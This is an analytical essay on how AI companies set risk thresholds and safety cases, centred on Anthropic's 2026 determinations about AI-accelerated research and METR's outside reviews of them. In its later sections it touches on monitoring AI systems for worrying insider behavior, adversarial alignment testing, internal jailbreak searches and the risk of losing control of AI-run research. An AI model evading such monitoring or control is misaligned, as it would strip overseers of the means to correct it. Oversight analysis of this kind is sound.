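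Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, mostly because Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that competitors would use the change as an excuse. They came to see it more favorably. The old promise let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, so it was less binding than many readers believed. The company kept its existing protections, and it now reports on important internal models as well as public ones. They think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but object that the company still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress.

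### What the first Risk Reports show

Anthropic has published two of these reports, which provide some evidence for both sides. The August report disclosed the classifier gap, which a narrow capability finding would have left out. Mowshowitz was skeptical of the reports at first but now welcomes them because they contain so much that the company did not have to reveal.

However, Anthropic missed the gap in its February report, which appeared while the gap was open, because it had not considered its human feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. It has since changed its February rating for biological and chemical risk from "very low" to "low". An assessment of the whole risk can be under-inclusive, just as a threshold can, because it covers only the parts that somebody thought to include.

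The ratings are also hard to check. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz would lean toward "medium" on the same evidence. As he points out, the three terms have no strict definitions, so "low risk" is no easier to apply than "meaningful uplift".

Putting numbers on the judgment helps only a little. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimates of the probability that a given group tries to develop a novel weapon, that an attempt succeeds, and that somebody then uses the weapon within a decade.

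| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A group makes an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Somebody uses the weapon within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three, for one group | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All three, for ten groups | About 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 50 |

The last row matches the overall range that Mowshowitz reports, which suggests that Anthropic assumed about ten groups. The high figure is 400 times the low one, and Mowshowitz considers some of the estimates too low. Figures this uncertain can show which assumptions matter most, but a company could use them to defend very different safeguards.

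Independent reviewers could test those assumptions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but The Next Web notes that it did not.

### Using both

OpenAI has moved toward combining the two approaches. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) introduced safety cases and required a review before staff start using a model that had been limited to research, and another before release. OpenAI still rates its models High or Critical. Google DeepMind had already planned to write a safety case once a model reaches one of its capability levels for misuse.

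A fixed threshold can determine when a company has to act and what minimum protections it needs, since people are most tempted to loosen those requirements before a release. The safety case can then show whether the protections are adequate for this model, given its tendencies, the ways to access it and the other models an attacker might combine with it. A company should not use a favorable safety case to disregard a crossed threshold, because the threshold would then no longer restrain anyone.

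Models below the threshold also need a safety case, though a shorter one may be enough. In its case for Tern, Larkfield would have to explain what happens when a criminal uses Tern to gain a foothold in a network, hands the network to Plover and works through a contractor's account. If Larkfield cannot explain that, Tern should have the heavier safeguards even though Tern never took over a network.

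## A worked case: Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, February to November 2026

Anthropic determined in February 2026 that it was below its threshold for automated research and development, and in November that it had met the threshold. The threshold concerns how much AI speeds up the development of better AI, and the fear is that models will improve faster than staff can test and protect them. METR reviewed the company's reasoning twice during this period, so outsiders can apply the six questions to a real determination and see where the answers were weak.

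| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic finds Claude Opus 4.6 below the threshold and publishes its first Risk Report |
| April | Policy version 3.1 settles what "two years of progress" means |
| May | METR reviews the February case |
| July 8 | Version 3.4 takes effect, with the words "observe or expect" |
| August 14 | In its second Risk Report, Anthropic puts the speedup at less than a factor of 2 |
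| November 2 | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR publishes a review of the August report and its own estimate for October |
| November 9 | Anthropic finds that Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold |
| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

### Is the definition clear?

The February policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean that models improve twice as fast as they used to, or that researchers get twice as much done, so that a team finishes two years of its old workload in one. Anthropic adopted the first meaning in version 3.1, in April. The current text adds that doubling researchers' productivity "is not the same idea".

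Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how far apart the two readings are. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. The estimate has three steps:

1. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If AI speeds up only the search for methods, that search has to go more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
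2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor. Going 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the labor needed to keep it up may be about 10 times the old amount.

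The table shows the effect smaller gains would have under the same model. It leaves out the third step and assumes that better methods account for either half or two-thirds of normal progress.

| Researchers' labor | Overall progress, if methods account for half | Overall progress, if methods account for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
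| 9 times | 2 times | 2.3 times |

Doubling the researchers' productivity would therefore speed up progress by only 20% to 30%. The model is crude, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. Still, no plausible adjustment makes the two readings equivalent.

For months, whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold depended on whether the threshold was read as being about productivity or progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discussed a reported fourfold gain in April. Redwood, an AI safety research group, thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four hours for each hour on the clock. A doubling is much easier to defend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter, but added that this almost certainly overstated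 the real gain. Anthropic had therefore probably crossed the threshold by the summer on the productivity reading, while people with access to its private data were still arguing in November about whether it had done so on the progress reading.

### Is the definition adequate and unbiased?

Anthropic chose the reading that is harder to meet while its staff were reporting large gains in productivity. By the tests for telling a clarification from a moved threshold, that choice deserves suspicion. But the chosen reading fits the original sentence better, because that sentence was about "AI progress". It also fits the danger better, because researchers who write twice as much code are a safety problem only if better models result.

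The July revision had the opposite effect, because a threshold is easier to meet when a company only has to expect something than when that thing must already have happened. Anthropic was also open about the changes. It publishes marked-up copies of each version, and its August report has a section on the updated threshold.

According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a close reading of the policy and the company's filings, version 3.4 gives two routes to the threshold. One is *substitution*: a model could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is *acceleration*, which has several conditions:

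- Anthropic observes or expects twice as much progress in a year as it would see at the baseline pace.
- The doubling holds against the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also against the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

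Measuring against the fastest earlier stretch, rather than the average, makes the threshold harder to reach. Suppose models gained 10 points a year on average before AI helped much, but 13 a year in their best long stretch. Doubling the best stretch requires 26 points a year, instead of the 20 needed to double the average. A company that wanted to avoid a finding that it had crossed the threshold could argue for a long time about which stretch counts.

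The last condition is sensible in principle. A one-time jump is less worrying than a self-reinforcing process because staff can catch up after a jump. But applying the condition requires a forecast, and honest people with the same data can forecast differently. The revised definition is clearer than the February sentence about what it measures, but it relies more on judgment about the future.

### Does the evidence show that AI was below the line?

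In February the finding about Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The lowest answer they could give was "under 50%", so estimates of 2% and 45% were recorded as the same answer. Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. One person never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that as a no.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assessed this evidence in May. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker model of its own, automating research in any field was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, and it had several objections:

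- The survey had few respondents, coarse answers and a framing that could affect the replies. METR's earlier research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. It considered the results little evidence about the overall level of risk.
- Anthropic's summary miscounted the missing reply.
- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully.

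METR recommended a larger sample, finer-grained answers and different framing. It also asked for other kinds of evidence, especially signs that would appear earlier.

The point about partial automation matters most because better survey technique would not have fixed the problem. If AI does 75% of the many small tasks in a research project in almost no time, and people do the rest at their old speed, the project takes a quarter of the time, as if it had four times the labor. At 89%, the gain is ninefold. Those are the two ends of Cotra's range. Yet people still do between a tenth and a quarter of the work, so a manager asked whether the AI could replace a researcher would correctly answer no. Sixteen people could therefore truthfully answer no to a survey about replacement while the company's progress was doubling.

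METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, although it rejected the report's argument for that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. But Opus 4.6 had been in use for some months by then, METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields.

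That position is reasonable, because a poorly supported finding may still be true, and readers of system cards should get used to it. But METR's extra evidence arrived after the release, when Anthropic had already acted on the finding. The absence of public reports is also better evidence about open, general use than about what happens inside an AI company, where this threshold applies. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published two versions of its review and advised people to read the one about the original text.

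*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of Anthropic's report by ai.rud.is, noted that the company's best task-based tests had saturated and that the company rated the risk from automated research "low" with noticeably less conviction. Anthropic's case now depended instead on measurements of how fast its models were improving.

### Which way did doubt count?

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

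METR had access to the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was plainly right, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress anywhere near that precisely. Anthropic's public sentence was accurate about the estimate, but anyone reading it would have assumed the estimate was well below two.

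METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models as of July 15, the last date the August report covered, had plausibly crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. METR also agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Low risk is consistent with crossing the threshold because METR regards the threshold as an early warning, meant to come while the danger is still small.

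If a threshold is meant as an early warning, doubtful cases should count as crossings, because a warning that comes only after a crossing is certain is not much use. Under the burden of proof in Anthropic's 2025 policy, a result of 1.97 against a limit of 2 would have counted as a crossing. In August 2026, Anthropic thought a crossing was plausible but told the public that it had not happened.

The July wording makes this harder to defend, because version 3.4, which had been in force for a week on July 15, covers a doubling that Anthropic *expects*. If progress was running at 1.97 times the baseline and was likely to accelerate further, Anthropic should have expected to pass 2 very soon. If further acceleration was unlikely, the threshold would not have been met even at 2.1. Near the threshold, the verdict therefore depended on whether progress would keep accelerating and hardly at all on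 the exact multiple.

Anthropic could have made a better argument for "not crossed", based on what caused the speedup. Zinner notes that the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the speedup of 2025, although it believed its models had become a key reason the faster pace was continuing. Someone who gave most weight to the first of these judgments could reasonably argue that the attribution condition was not yet met. This is a different argument from "less than a factor of 2", which was the only one of the two that gave readers a number.

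#### METR's estimate for October

METR then made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drawing on eleven weeks of access, from August 12 to October 29. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people reviewed internal benchmark scores, computing data and staffing data, and held about fifteen interviews. METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and free use of their models.

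Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is a composite score that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

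| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Composite score, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Composite score, other reasonable analyses | From 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Composite score, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates METR's uncertainty. It accounts for uncertainty in each model's score, but not in the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. A slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later increase look larger than it was, which is the baseline problem again.

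METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration did not happen. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Even if the main interval is accurate, it leaves roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2, assuming the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Under the cost rule for borderline models, that probability justifies the heavier measures unless they cost at least 40% of the loss they would prevent.

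The estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9 once METR counted the newest internal models, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). He thinks that with public models alone, one could still have argued for a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. An outsider who analyzed the published scores correctly could therefore have reached the wrong verdict.

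#### How much of it was AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher described trying many ideas that used to be skipped because each took a day or two to program. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

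*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, calculates that METR's figures imply a speedup of about 1.7 from AI alone. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a log scale gives nearly the same number (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Although this speedup is less than 2, it does not by itself put Anthropic below the threshold, because the policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% is substantial.

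On November 6, Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The estimate of a tenfold gain in labor is close to what staff reported in October. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, they estimated an average gain of about 12 times from its best internal model. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. It should not count for much, since METR had a low opinion of even a more formal survey in May.

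### Do the criteria track the danger?

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and it gave its next updates in its prospectus, which describes a company and its risks to investors. In the first version, of October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it reported a determination that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

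One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it believed this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

The two documents are consistent, despite appearing to contradict each other. The system card is about one model, while the determination in the prospectus is about where Anthropic's research as a whole is heading. Similarly, a town's flood plan might take effect either when the river reaches three meters or when forecasters expect it to. If the river is at 2.9 meters on Tuesday and is forecast to reach 3.3 on Thursday, the plan is already in effect even though the river is still below three meters.

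This fits poorly with the usual argument, in which a company finds that a *model* is below a threshold and concludes that the lighter safeguards are enough. On the acceleration route, the classification applies to the company's research program. The premise about Mythos 5.2 can be true and still give no reason to think the lighter measures are enough, because the heavier ones no longer depend on that model. Someone who read only the system card on November 9 would have been wrong about Anthropic within a day. The correction was easy to miss. Zinner looked for a separate announcement in the company's newsroom and on its policy page and found none.

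Expected acceleration is a better guide to the danger than observed acceleration. Benchmarks show a faster trend only after researchers have built the faster-improving models, so a company that waits for the trend takes its precautions late. Anthropic has admitted that it missed an acceleration before, which is good evidence that this happens. The acceleration route also addresses METR's objection from May, because a company can meet the threshold that way while people still do part of the research.

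The measure itself is less satisfactory, because composite benchmark scores mostly reflect tasks with clear answers, and research is full of decisions that have none, such as which question to pursue next. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November 20, found that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

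If this kind of judgment limits research, the acceleration may level off once AI has taken over the programming, in which case the condition about further acceleration would not be met. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR, which saw far more than the benchmarks, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how strong that conclusion is.

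#### What outsiders could not see

A finding based on expectations depends on forecasts, and Anthropic withheld them. The prospectus did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts of how future models would score but could not share them. It could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

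Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

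The reason has some merit, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would increase the danger if competitors followed it. But it is a better reason to withhold methods than results. A competitor would learn very little about how to speed up research from a forecast that progress will reach, say, 2.5 times the baseline by the spring, and outsiders could later check whether Anthropic's expectations were accurate. As things stand, METR thinks readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz prefers the redacted report to none, and suggests that Congress ask for the full one.

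### Do the lighter safeguards cover what remains?

Anthropic's policy did not formally require the measures attached to the threshold for as long as the company considered itself below it. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, as METR thinks plausible, it spent almost four months above it without those measures being formally due. At double the old pace, its models would have improved as much in that time as they used to in eight months. METR's view that the catastrophic risk was low in July is therefore less reassuring about the end of that period than about the start.

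Zinner lists what the company plans to do once it meets the threshold:

- It will record critical AI-development activity and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders, whether people or AI systems. Anthropic calls this "eyes on everything".
- It will pursue ambitious security research.
- It will assess its models' alignment systematically, by examining their inner workings and by testing them with deliberate attacks.
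- It will make its internal search for jailbreaks better than the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them.
- It will describe its progress in Risk Reports, subject to outside review.

The monitoring plan fits the danger best. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that as Claude takes over more of the work, the company could lose sight of processes that people may then struggle to understand or control. To regain control, people would need at least a record of what happened. The search for jailbreaks fits less well. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that Anthropic completed this goal on October 6, five weeks before the finding and almost three months ahead of schedule. But the goal covered the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which stop customers from misusing a model but don't address research that moves too fast for Anthropic's staff to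 follow.

The stronger measures for this threshold are only recommendations to the industry, so the practical effect of the November finding is hard to determine. The company told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", with further reports to come.

The rule requiring outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports may also need interpreting, because it applies only when a *model* has passed this threshold. The November finding is about expected progress, and Anthropic has not found that any released model meets the threshold. Read literally, the rule might not apply to Anthropic's next report, although a reading based on the rule's purpose would call for review. Anthropic could settle the doubt by announcing now that it will treat the rule as applying.

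Two later steps deal with pace more directly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes an October plan for a policy framework on the speed of AI development, to supplement rules about releasing dangerous models. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), presents the company's voluntary steps alongside principles for legislation.

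The pause goes beyond the measures on Zinner's list, but halting general releases does not by itself slow the AI-accelerated research that the threshold covers. Anthropic's researchers use its newest models before the public does, and a model that is never released can still help build the next one. Whether the pause reduces this danger depends on how Anthropic uses those models internally during it.

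When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2, version 3.4 was still the current policy, so the company had not rewritten the threshold in the three weeks after meeting it. Because the wording is the same, anyone can check the next Risk Report against the conditions that applied in July and ask for the forecast that Anthropic relied on in November.
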